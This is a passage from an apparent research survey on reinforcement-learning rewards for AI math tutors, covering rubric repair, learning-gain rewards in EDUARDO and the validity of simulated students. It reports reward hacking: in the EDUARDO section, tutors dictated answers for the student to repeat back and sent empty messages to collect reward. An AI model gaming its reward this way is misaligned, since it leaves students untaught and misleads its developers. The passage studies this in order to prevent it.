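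Comparing two answers can reveal a flaw only if one of them lacks it. *Rubric Armor*, by a different group of Yang and colleagues, searches for flaws the rubric misses before training begins. One language model writes an answer that passes every criterion but is bad in some way. A separate judge must confirm that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times.

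For a question about the capital of France, the attacking answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the revision adds a check on the other facts. On pairs of answers with a known preference, the repaired rubrics scored the preferred answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics.

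Writing out the bad answer is important. When the attacking model only described possible flaws, accuracy was lower, at 71.7%. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, which grew from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark. In training, the repaired rubrics produced the best result on every measure that adjusts for length or style, as one would expect if the repairs had reduced the reward for padding. The weak point is the judge that confirms the flaws, because the rubric will still miss any flaw the judge doesn't recognize.

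### A rubric for a tutor

The algebra rubric from earlier gives 3 points for a guiding question, 3 for naming the error, 1 for encouragement and 5 for not revealing the answer. With 5 of its 12 points on avoidance, it is better balanced than the medical rubrics. But it guards against only one bad habit. Consider this reply:

"Great effort! You multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. What does a bracket mean? Why do we use them? Can you state the rule in your own words? Where have you seen it before?"

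The barrage of questions scores 12 out of 12, while the question about x = 1, which many teachers would prefer, scores 8. The rubric has no criterion for not wearing the student out, so training would favour the barrage.

Adding a 5-point criterion, "asks only one question", changes the scores to 12/17 for the barrage and 13/17 for the question about x = 1. That puts them in the right order, but by only one point. The criterion also misses the tiredness that builds up when a tutor asks one question per turn for twenty turns. PEARL's judge marked cognitive load, but its conversations still more than doubled in length until Chang and colleagues deducted marks for length. Such a deduction also penalizes long conversations with students who need them.

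The criterion "asks a guiding question" has the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. A lenient judge might accept "Does that make sense?" A tighter version would be "asks the student to work out or compare something at the step where she went wrong". A program could handle part of the leakage criterion by checking whether any value the tutor gives for x equals 3, but it would miss a tutor that leaves the student only 9 ÷ 3 to work out.

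Before training, a developer could ask a few teachers to write the worst reply they can that still gets full marks, as *Rubric Armor* does with language models. After training, the comparison from the medical study is worth repeating with people. Teachers would read conversations from the original and trained tutors, without the rubric and without knowing which is which, and say which tutor they would rather give their students. If they choose the original even though the rubric score has gone up, their reasons may show which criteria are missing.

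## Does a reward for learning gain produce teaching?

People who write a rubric have to foresee bad habits such as the barrage of questions. Rewarding the student's later results seems to avoid this work, because a tutor that wears the student out or does her thinking for her should leave her with a worse test score. If good teaching is what raises the score, nobody has to define it. The most direct test of that condition is EDUARDO, a tutor that Macina and colleagues released in October 2026. They trained it in four sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, with the same simulated student that TutorRL used.

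### A new problem and no tutor's notes

In TutorRL's test, the student could copy the answer from the conversation. EDUARDO's test instead gives the student a new problem that needs the same method, and a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", leaving only what the student wrote.

The algebra student's new problem might be 5(x + 2) = 35. If the tutor told her that x is 3 and she answered "OK, x is 3", her notes won't help her with the new equation. They contain the rule she needs if the tutor asked her to try x = 1 and she wrote "I get 15 and 7, so the 3 has to multiply the 4 too".

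Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems by changing the numbers or the story of each original and keeping the method. In one original, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the task is to find m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. In its variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the task is to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. The quick way to do both is to substitute without solving the equation. Gemini then solved each variant in a fresh session, and the team kept the variant only if the two answers matched. They also discarded variants that were very easy for the student model or much easier or harder than the original. This left 8,671 pairs. On its own, the student model solves about 29% of the originals and 28% of the variants.

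EDUARDO's three conditions are a new problem, hidden notes, and a penalty for telling. Two pass-or-fail gates impose the penalty. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads what the student could see and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides.

- The correctness gate fails a tutor that says something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake standing. It also fails a tutor that never engages with the problem, or that has the student repeat its own words.
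- The no-handover gate fails a tutor that gives the final answer before the student has it, names the key method before she has tried anything, or leaves her only arithmetic. Phrasing the step as a question doesn't help. "What do you get when you factor out x?" fails, because the tutor has chosen the step.

The tutor may still name a method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate one on a different example.

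### The reward

The student model attempts the new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times afterwards. If its success rate rises,

gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

and if it doesn't rise, the gain is simply the difference. The reward is then

reward = gain × length factor, if the dialogue passes both gates

reward = −0.2, if it fails either gate

Suppose the student solves the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before tutoring and 8 of 16 after. The success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which is a third of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.33. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 also gives a gain of 0.33.

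The length factor applies only to positive gains and depends on the length of each message, not on the number of messages. Messages of up to 150 tokens are not penalized. The factor is 0.8 at 225 tokens and 0.5 at 300. A second factor does the same for the tutor's private reasoning, with a limit of 512 tokens per turn.

| Dialogue | Success before | Success after | Gates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
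| Short messages | 0.25 | 0.50 | passed | 0.33 |
| Every message 225 tokens long | 0.25 | 0.50 | passed | 0.27 |
| Tutor gives the solution | 0.25 | 0.50 | failed | −0.20 |
| Honest tutor confuses the student | 0.50 | 0.25 | passed | −0.25 |

The last row shows an oddity of the formula. A tutor that follows the rules but leaves the student worse off can score lower than one that gives away the answer. It is unclear how often this happened in training, but on problems where the student often does worse after tutoring, it would weaken the incentive not to give away the answer.

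The gates work much like TutorRL's "hard" version, but the penalty has less reward to offset. Macina and colleagues argue that telling the student the answer earns no extra reward under their test, so any modest penalty is enough. They used −0.2 for all four model sizes without tuning it.

### The same gain with twice the telling

To see what each condition contributes, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor three times, leaving out one condition each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, counted the handovers on 494 new problems. The last two columns give the share of the tutor's replies that a separate model scored higher than a human teacher's on two sets of tutoring dialogues, MathDial and Eedi.

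| Version | Gain on the new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to teacher, MathDial | Preferred to teacher, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words left visible | +0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Test on the tutored problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

The four tutors' learning gains are almost identical. Each gain has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the differences between them are too small to distinguish the tutors. But the tutor trained without gates gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as the one trained with them.

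This result is surprising because the new problem and the hidden notes were supposed to make telling useless. They do make a bare answer useless, but a tutor can also explain the whole method, and the student can repeat it in its own message, which isn't hidden. If the algebra student writes "multiply both terms, so 3x + 12 = 21", that line helps with 5(x + 2) = 35 whether she worked it out or copied it, because the simulated student is a language model and the text in its input is the same in both cases. Macina and colleagues report that its gain levels off at about 0.24 either way.

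During development, the designers caught the tutor exploiting the outcome reward by telling the student the answer and asking for it back. They also saw tutors send empty messages and get rewarded for progress the student made unaided. The correctness gate covers both tricks with rules against dictated replies and against not engaging with the problem. So even with an outcome reward, the designers ended up writing rules against specific bad habits.

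GRPO compares each dialogue's reward with the average for its group, so equal gains leave the habit of telling in place. (The team used a more stable variation of GRPO, but only the comparison within a group matters here.) Suppose a group has 16 dialogues on one problem. The tutor tells in eight and asks in eight, and both kinds earn 0.24 on average. Neither kind is above the group's average, so training does not favor either one. With the gates added, the telling dialogues get a reward of −0.2, the group's average falls to 0.02, and the advantages become about −0.97 for telling and +0.97 for asking. In the paper's words, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned", so a model that starts with a strong habit of telling keeps it unless something like this penalty pushes against it.

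A behaviour can also spread when the reward does not specify it, if it tends to accompany success. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained with a reward that checked only the final answer. Training still moved the model towards the style of its "thinking" mode, because responses in that style had higher advantages on average. An outcome reward shapes behaviour only where the behaviour affects the measured outcome.

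The pattern is starker in untrained models. Given EDUARDO's tutoring instructions, Qwen3-14B handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 5%, yet their simulated learning gains were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.21.

The ablation figures need some caution, partly because each version was trained only once, at one model size. The 13% for the version with visible notes is unreliable because that tutor's reasoning overran the limit so often that 27% of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't reveal the answer. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model's messages are empty 70% of the time for the same reason, so nobody knows how often it would have given away the answer before training. The 61% therefore shows what the gates prevented, but not whether training without them made the tutor give away answers more or less often.

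The team removed each condition in turn but never removed the learning gain, so a tutor trained on the conditions alone, with no test of the student, might have behaved just as well. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did run that comparison for TutorRL. Their student gained less when the tutor was trained without the solve rate, but the answer was still visible in their set-up.

A telling rate of 31% is high for a tutor that loses reward whenever the training judge detects telling. One likely reason is that Gemini recognizes handovers that the smaller training judge misses.

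### Why TutorRL did so badly here

TutorRL's handover rate is 83% in EDUARDO's environment, far above the 5% to 25% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured for their own tutors trained with a penalty. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of a handover.

TutorRL instructed its judge to accept a tutor that confirms, corrects and clarifies step by step, and to reject one that gives the full answer at the start or reveals all the key steps in one message. A dialogue can fail under EDUARDO's rules for one badly timed hint. The calculator dialogue would probably fail under those rules because of its hint about 9².

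The instructions to the tutor also differ. EDUARDO's tell the tutor to wait for the student's attempt and let her choose the method, and the TutorRL model was never trained with them. Comparing the TutorRL model's 83% with the smallest EDUARDO model's 31% therefore unfairly favours EDUARDO, which was trained with the instructions used in the test and started from a newer model.

When the student attempted a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, it gained 0.13 after working with TutorRL's tutor and 0.14 after working with the same model before training. Training may have made the tutor better at getting the student through the tutored problem, but it did not improve the student's gain on the next one.

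### Tests outside the training environment

Because the simulated gain barely differs between good and bad tutors, Macina and colleagues rely on outside benchmarks for their evidence. They took 500 human tutoring dialogues from each of MathDial and Eedi, cut each dialogue off partway through, had the model write the tutor's next message, and compared it with the human teacher's.

The scoring model for this comparison comes from *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025). It is a small language model trained on pairs of replies, where the better reply contains a guiding question or probes the student's understanding and the worse one contains part of the solution. On 482 pairs in which an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply, it scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Leading general-purpose reward models did only slightly better than chance, which suggests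 that a good chat reply is different from a good teaching reply.

| Size | MathDial, before → after training | Eedi, before → after | Solution handed over, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% | unreliable → 31% |
| 9B | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% | unreliable → 25% |
| 14B | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% | 98% → 32% |
| 27B | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% | 9% → 9% |

The two smallest models improved greatly, though some of the gain may come only from learning to finish a message before running out of tokens. At 14B, telling fell by two-thirds and the preference scores barely changed. At 27B, the tutor improved on MathDial and got slightly worse on Eedi, a drop small enough to be chance. Its rate of telling did not change, because it was already low before training. Gemini's rating of its factual accuracy over whole dialogues fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, which is odd because accuracy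 has its own gate.

Across the wider MathTutorBench tasks, which include finding students' mistakes, the 27B model averaged 0.79, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.80. The 27B model also solved problems as well as before.

The 89% preference over human teachers is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring model and the no-handover gate both penalize a tutor for supplying parts of the solution. The scoring model is independent of the training judge, but its criteria for good teaching overlap with what the gates already enforce. Zhang, Ross and colleagues argue more broadly in *When Help is Unhelpful* that benchmarks of this kind always reward holding back, whether or not the student needed help at that moment.

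### Training compared with a better prompt

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorMoments, around that objection. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions with American pupils and marked the points where the tutor had to choose between making the task easier (scaffolding) and asking the pupil to think harder (rigour). A language model takes over as tutor at each point for three messages, with another model playing the pupil. A scoring program checks whether the model tutor did what the teachers thought was needed, and whether it helped too much.

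Each model runs under two prompts, a plain one that tells it to use everything it knows about great tutoring and another that describes the trade-off the benchmark measures. Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with a simulated pupil and judge they chose themselves, so their scores can't be compared with the original ones.

| Tutor | Rigour, plain prompt | Rigour, told the rubric | Avoids over-helping, plain prompt | Avoids over-helping, told the rubric |
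|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Under the plain prompt, EDUARDO scores best on avoiding over-help and on scaffolding (0.96, up from 0.60 before training), and only Claude scores higher on rigour. When the models are given the rubric, all three frontier models score higher than EDUARDO on rigour (0.79 to 0.92, against 0.67).

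The first two rows show that a paragraph of instructions containing the rubric raised the model's rigour score more than training did. The instructions raised it from 0.31 to 0.60, and training alone raised it to 0.44. With both, it reached 0.67. The scores look like fractions of 48 moments. If they are, training added three moments to what the prompt had already achieved.

Scores also depended on the prompt in the larger original experiment, which tested seven models on 520 moments. Changing the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's rigour score from 0.21 to 0.83 and GPT-5.5's from 0.05 to 0.53. The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.18, but the teachers had picked moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so this is not a fair measure of human teaching.

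The prompt has an advantage partly because it describes the test to the model being tested. The rigour score is also the least reliable. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the original scoring program found 90% of the scaffolding that teachers had noted but only 55% of the pushes for rigour. Ai2, which created the benchmark, adds in *TutorMoments* (2026) that the scores describe what tutors do, not whether anyone learned.

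Training also has practical advantages. EDUARDO behaves this way without special instructions, which matters if a pupil just types "can you tutor me?" but matters less to a developer who controls the prompt. It also used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per message, compared with about 970 for the untrained model. Part of that reduction comes from the length factor.

Other evidence on prompts is mixed. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) compared a large prompted model with a trained 7-billion-parameter one. The prompted model leaked less often (in 6.7% of cases), but the trained model scored higher on the paper's main teaching measure (0.633 against 0.367). One of the paper's reward designs made the tutor worse on that measure than imitation training alone. In the 2025 MathTutorBench results, a longer teaching prompt raised GPT-4o's preference rate over teachers from 50% to 82% but made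 no difference for SocraticLM, a specialized tutor. The LearnLM team turned to training in 2024 because prompts gave inconsistent results, but that argument looks much weaker for the best current models.

### What training found and what it lost

TutorMoments sorts each tutor action into one of 13 kinds of move, so Macina and colleagues could see how training had changed the moves the 27B model made under the plain prompt.

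| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Praise and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The first two rows follow directly from the gates. Requests for justification also rise, even though the reward has no term for them. In one replay, the pupil has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that one keeps adding 2 and the other keeps multiplying by 2. EDUARDO instead asks, "What's the key difference between Katie's sequence and Tom's?", and the pupil gives the explanation.

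Macina and colleagues call this discovery. A pupil who explains her reasoning writes down something she can reuse on the next problem, which is what the hidden-notes test rewards. Some of the increase in justification occurs because the other moves take up a larger share when the tutor stops explaining. If those moves had all grown in proportion, justification would have risen to about 13%. It rose to 22%, so training did favour justification over the other moves.

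However, the reward for learning gain was not the only influence on the tutor's moves. The tutor's instructions during training say that students remember best what they "choose, work out, and put into their own words", which fairly clearly suggests asking students to do those things. The correctness gate also penalizes having the student repeat the tutor's words, which leaves asking for the student's own words as the alternative. It is hard to tell how much the learning gain contributed without a count of moves for the tutor trained without gates.

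The largest increase was in guiding questions, which is not clearly an improvement. TutorMoments defines these as leading questions that funnel the pupil towards a particular answer without asking for independent reasoning. In another replay, EDUARDO chooses every step and the pupil carries it out. It asks for the second term of a sequence, then for the rule, then what to do to 6 to get the third term.

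The tutor model stopped setting independent work, since this doesn't raise the reward within a dialogue about one problem. Letting the pupil work alone uses up a turn in which she might have written something useful. Models that have been told the rubric are narrow in a similar but milder way. Ai2 found that they push for rigour mostly by asking for explanations, while human tutors are much more likely to let pupils work on their own.

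A longer training episode might bring independent work back, for example one with five problems and the tutor present for the first three. But the reward would then arrive later, making it even harder to tell which turn had earned it. Encouragement stayed rare because it makes no difference to this simulated student, which can't get discouraged, and longer episodes wouldn't change that. Macina and colleagues suggest adding further objectives to the reward, but for encouragement, someone would have to write down what good encouragement looks like.

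## Can simulated students stand in for real ones?

A real child can get discouraged, but nothing in EDUARDO's training would teach the tutor that. When a simulated student supplies the reward, training can exploit any difference between that student and a person. The tutor isn't penalized for rambling if the simulated student reads long messages as carefully as short ones, and it doesn't need to be convincing if the student accepts every correction.

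Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can be rewarded for the wrong thing in this way without anyone noticing, and that a simulated student can sound realistic but react unrealistically to teaching. Few researchers check for this. *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which only 3% of studies that simulated learners validated the finished model.

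### The competence paradox

Most simulated students are capable language models instructed to act like struggling pupils. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a model trained to be good at everything to know only part of a subject. A prompt can't make the model forget how brackets work. The model tends to reason as an expert would and then add mistakes, which may not be consistent with one another.

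The algebra student wrote 3x + 4 = 21 because she thinks the 3 multiplies only the x. She should also turn 5(x + 2) = 35 into 5x + 2 = 35. A model playing her might copy the first mistake but then divide both sides of the new equation by 5, which avoids expanding the bracket. Its messages would still sound natural, so a teacher or a judge could easily miss the inconsistency.

Simulated learning can go wrong in the same way. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, asked models of that time to answer as a fifth grader, then showed them teaching material and tested them again. The models often failed to stick to the child's limited knowledge and answered perfectly. A tutor rewarded for the learning gain of such a student would get a high reward for almost any lesson.

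Yuan and colleagues want developers to write down what the simulated student knows at each moment, where its errors come from, and how teaching changes its knowledge. For the algebra student, the specification might be that she can solve 3x + 12 = 21, that she multiplies only the first term in a bracket, and that she stops doing this once she sees that her expansion and the original expression have different values at x = 1. A valid simulator would then repeat this mistake on every similar bracket, give explanations consistent with the mistake, and otherwise work at her level.

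Yuan and colleagues also propose a label for how much a developer has specified about the student. At E0, the developer has not stated what the student knows. At E1, the developer fixes the student's knowledge in advance, and at E2, updates it as the course advances. At E3, the developer gives the student explicit misconceptions that cause its errors. At E4, the developer has fitted both the knowledge and the way it changes to records of real learners. The label makes claims easier to check, but a model given the specification still knows the rule for brackets, even if the student it simulates should not. Keeping the model to the specification probably takes some control outside the prompt, as Yuan and colleagues also suggest.

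### How simulated replies compare with real ones

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real students using 1,911 online chats from the learning platform Eedi. In each chat, a trained tutor helped a middle-school pupil with a multiple-choice maths problem. The team gave the simulator the real conversation up to some point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared that with what the pupil had actually written.

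They used seven measures. The table shows whether the two messages did the same kind of thing (such as answering or asking for information), whether they were both right or both wrong, and, when the pupil made a mistake, whether the simulator made the same one. The other four were estimated changes in knowledge, similarity of meaning, word overlap, and how well the tutor's real next message followed from the simulated one.

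| Simulator | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning before it replies | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the same chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Small Llama model trained on real chats | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The instruction in the first row is TutorRL's with minor changes, but TutorRL gave it to a much weaker model. The summary in the third row can give away the pupil's mistakes, yet the model still reproduced fewer than one in five of them. Three people with experience of teaching maths marked 190 turns and found a similar pattern.

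Matching one pupil's exact mistake is a harsh test, because another real pupil would often make a different mistake at the same point, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator could score. Training a tutor takes a believable mix of pupils rather than a copy of one particular pupil. The prompted models don't provide that mix either, because they mostly answer correctly. Training on real chats brought the share of correct answers closer to the pupils', but the trained models wrote in much the same way whichever pupil they were imitating.

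The wording also differed. Real pupils wrote about 4 words per message, a prompted model that had seen an example chat wrote about 11, and the trained Llama model wrote about 2. When a tutor asked one pupil whether they were happy to enter their answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini thanked the tutor and named the option in a punctuated sentence.

Martynova and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored pupils simulated by GPT-3.5, averaging about 35 conversations each. The teachers found the pupils' confusion about maths and their reactions to feedback fairly realistic, but not their emotions. The conversations were part of MathDial, a larger dataset in which teachers rated 79% of conversations as typical of a sixth grader.

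Eight of the 12 said that some of their own pupils go quiet or give up when they are stuck, which the simulated ones never did. Ten found the simulated pupils attentive, and several described real pupils with very little interest in being there. The simulated pupils rarely asked questions, sometimes leapt from confusion to understanding, and could abandon a solution as soon as the teacher questioned it. They also wrote 68% of the words in a conversation, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in other datasets. (Those datasets include whole classes and language lessons, so the comparison is rough.)

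GPT-3.5 is now very old, and 12 teachers is a small group. Still, their ratings suggest that a conversation can seem typical to a teacher even when the simulated pupil lacks much of what makes real pupils hard to teach.

### Training a simulator on one student's records

*StudentSim*, from Microsoft Research, trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so *StudentSim* first trained a small Qwen model on records from 100 to 200 other people in the same subject, then continued training on the individual's own records, which ranged from 73 for an English learner to 1,000 for a chess player.

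Each simulator was scored on two abilities. Fidelity is how well its answers match those of the person it simulates, such as the move a player chose. Guidance responsiveness is how often it reaches the correct answer after reading the problem, the person's wrong answer and a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
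|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

StudentSim's gain in fidelity over GPT-5.4 is large only in chess, where the comparison favours StudentSim because its simulators had access to move predictions from Maia2 and GPT-5.4 did not. Maia2, an existing model of human play, scores 0.45 by itself, and StudentSim improves on that by about 6 points. In maths, the gain over GPT-5.4 is about 26 answers out of 990.

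A deeper problem with responsiveness is that it counts the simulator's correct answers without comparing them with what the real student did next. A simulator that corrected itself after any message would score a perfect 1. The chess and maths records contained no tutoring, so language models wrote the guidance after being given the right answer, and all of it was meant to help. Suppose good guidance leads 60% of real students to the right answer and vague guidance leads 20%. If the simulator reaches the right answer 92% of the time with either, a tutor trained on it won't learn to prefer good guidance.

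The team defends the measure by comparing it with dynamic assessment, which tests what a learner can do with help. They also say that collecting real students' next answers for every piece of guidance would cost too much. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes whether 0.918 reflects more realistic student behavior than 0.710 or just more compliant behavior.

The team then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. Eight competitive players rated its advice without knowing which tutor had written it:

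| Tutor's training | Responses free of seriously misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Reward from GPT-5.4 playing the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Reward from StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

These results can't show that the better simulator made the better tutor. The StudentSim reward also penalized misdescribing the board and straying from a questioning style, and the GPT-5.4 reward had neither penalty. The biggest gains are in accuracy and personalization, and the players judged personalization for a student who likes to learn through questions, so the two penalties could explain much of the improvement. The gap in guidance is only 0.23 points. Nobody tested whether any chess player improved.

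### A weak model that doesn't have to pretend

Another way around the competence paradox is to use a student model that really can't do the work. TutorRL and EDUARDO do this with a frozen Llama model, whose mistakes come from real gaps.

*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) gives some support for simulating students without asking a model to act like one. In its experiments, language models worked through exercises in existing tutoring software, which marked each step, and the marked steps stayed in the models' prompts. The models' error rates fell with practice much as human students' do. But learning from marks on individual steps is simpler than learning from a tutor's questions.

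A weak model also has different gaps from a child. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found that strong models outperformed the average student in every grade tested. Weaker models sometimes matched the average student in a grade, but only by coincidence, and no combination of model and prompt matched students across subjects and grades. Llama may get a long calculation wrong that a careful pupil would get right, and may never show the misconception that the 3 multiplies only the x. A tutor trained with Llama becomes good at correcting Llama's mistakes, but not necessarily a pupil's.

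A frozen model also remembers differently from a person. It can use anything in the conversation until the text is removed from its input, and then it loses that text completely. Because it doesn't forget gradually, as a person does, a tutor trained with it would not learn when to review.

### The ordering standard

Defenders of simulation can accept all of this and still argue that a simulated student only has to rank good and bad teaching, through its responses, in the same order as a real student would, even if the two differ in other ways. John Self, a founder of research on AI in education, compared simulated learners to the small models that engineers test in wind tunnels to learn about aircraft. Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence to simulate student learning behavior*, similarly argue that a virtual student should respond to an instructor's feedback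 in a similar way to a real one but need not get the same test scores.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports this defence. Suppose three dialogues would raise a real student's success rate by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise a simulated student's by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The simulated gains are far too high, but subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1 in both cases. In general, if

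simulated gain = a + b × real gain, with b above zero

then a and b cancel out and training proceeds exactly as it would with real students. If only the order is right, the sizes of the pushes change, but the best dialogue still gets the biggest one.

The order has to hold for whatever the tutor might learn to do, though, including things that ordinary tutors rarely do. Suppose the algebra student's tutor has three possible habits:

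| Habit | Real gain | Simulated gain | Advantage with real student | Advantage with simulated student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One well-chosen question at a time | 0.30 | 0.50 | +1.13 | 0 |
| "Look at the bracket again" | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Twenty questions in a row | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.76 | +1.00 |

A developer who compared only the first two habits would find that the simulator ranks them correctly. But training would then move the tutor towards the third, because the simulated student never gets tired.

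### Whether anyone has tested the order

Older simulated learners have passed tests of this kind. Weitekamp and colleagues describe programs that learn explicit rules from a few worked steps, and some predicted the results of teaching experiments before researchers fitted them to any student data. But these programs work inside structured exercises and can't hold an open conversation with a tutor.

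For language models, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 66 crowdworkers held 450 maths-tutoring chats with nine language models and rated their tutors. GPT-4o then played the student with the same tutors and also rated them. Across 27 combinations of tutor and difficulty level, the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.61 with a plain prompt and 0.77 when GPT-4o also had a profile of how each crowdworker communicates.

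The agreement is decent, but it doesn't show that simulated students can stand in for real ones when training a tutor. The participants were adults who chose their own problems, and the profiles came from the same chats that the simulator was meant to reproduce. The nine tutors ranged from very weak to strong, which made them easier to rank than the dialogues GRPO compares, which all come from a single tutor. Most importantly, the participants rated their experience but never took a later test.

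Students' opinions can be hard to simulate. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared six models' ratings of feedback on biology questions with those of 321 Japanese high-school students. Without information about the students, the models' rank correlations with the group's average ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. Correlations with individual students' ratings were often around 0.1, though giving the models examples of a student's earlier ratings raised the best of these to 0.48. The models also overrated very detailed feedback, so a tutor trained on their ratings would probably write too much.

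He-Yueya and colleagues came closer to simulating learning. Instead of having GPT-3.5 play the students, they asked it to predict test scores for 120 invented students after different lessons. Its predictions reproduced two well-known findings, one that beginners benefit from structured guidance that more advanced learners don't need, and another about the effect of varying the practice examples. This shows that a model can rank teaching methods correctly, but the findings may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

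A small classroom pilot shows how a simulation can mislead. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) first tested a university tutor on simulated learners, and an automated judge rated its adaptive feedback above the target. In the pilot that followed, only three of the eight master's students who answered a survey agreed that the tutor adapted properly when they said they were unsure. The paper acknowledges that the simulated test was circular, because the simulated learners' mental states were generated with the same family of formulas that the tutor uses to infer them.

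*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that an effect measured on simulated people may differ from the effect on real ones. In one test on Amazon's website, though, 1,000 simulated shoppers responded to a design change in the same direction as human shoppers. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for tutoring, which would compare how several tutors rank by simulated learning gain with how they rank by what real students learn from them.

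### What the simulated students leave out

Until someone does, the known gaps between simulated and real students at least suggest where the order is likely to be wrong. Yuan and colleagues list forgetting, help-seeking that depends on confidence, and getting worse when support is removed. The teachers in the MathDial interviews add frustration, embarrassment, giving up and arguing back. In the LEA pilot, two students got tired of the tutor's praise, and one pasted the tutor's own words back to move the conversation on.

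| Missing from the simulated student | Tutor fault this would hide |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | Stops at the first correct answer and never returns to the idea |
| Boredom and tiredness | Writes long messages, asks endless questions or repeats the same praise |
| Frustration and embarrassment | Holds back help from a student who is badly stuck |
| Giving up or going quiet | Doesn't notice when it has lost the student |
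| Asking for help | Leaves no room for questions or answers them badly |
| Arguing back | States a correction without giving a convincing reason |
| Getting worse without support | Never lets the student work alone |
| Pretending to understand | Accepts its own words, repeated back, as evidence of learning |

Developers already fill some of these gaps with hand-written rules. EDUARDO's penalty for long messages roughly imitates the effect of a reader's boredom. A developer could also program the simulated student to quit after five unhelpful questions, but the tutor might then learn to stop at four. A more realistic rule would have to be based on data from real students, and such data are hard to get. Scarlatos and colleagues found few signs of emotion in the Eedi chats, and pupils who have given up often stop typing.

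## Do people learn more from tutors trained to teach well?

A test taken by real students avoids the problems of simulated ones, but few researchers give one. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of language-model tutors. They found that 87.5% rated the quality of the teaching, while 38.6% measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. They also placed each study on a ladder according to the strongest claim about learners that it could support:

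| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A single response or component works | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| The tutor affects later behaviour or success at a task | 17 |
| Real people learned something | 9 |
| The learning carried over to new material or lasted | 1 |

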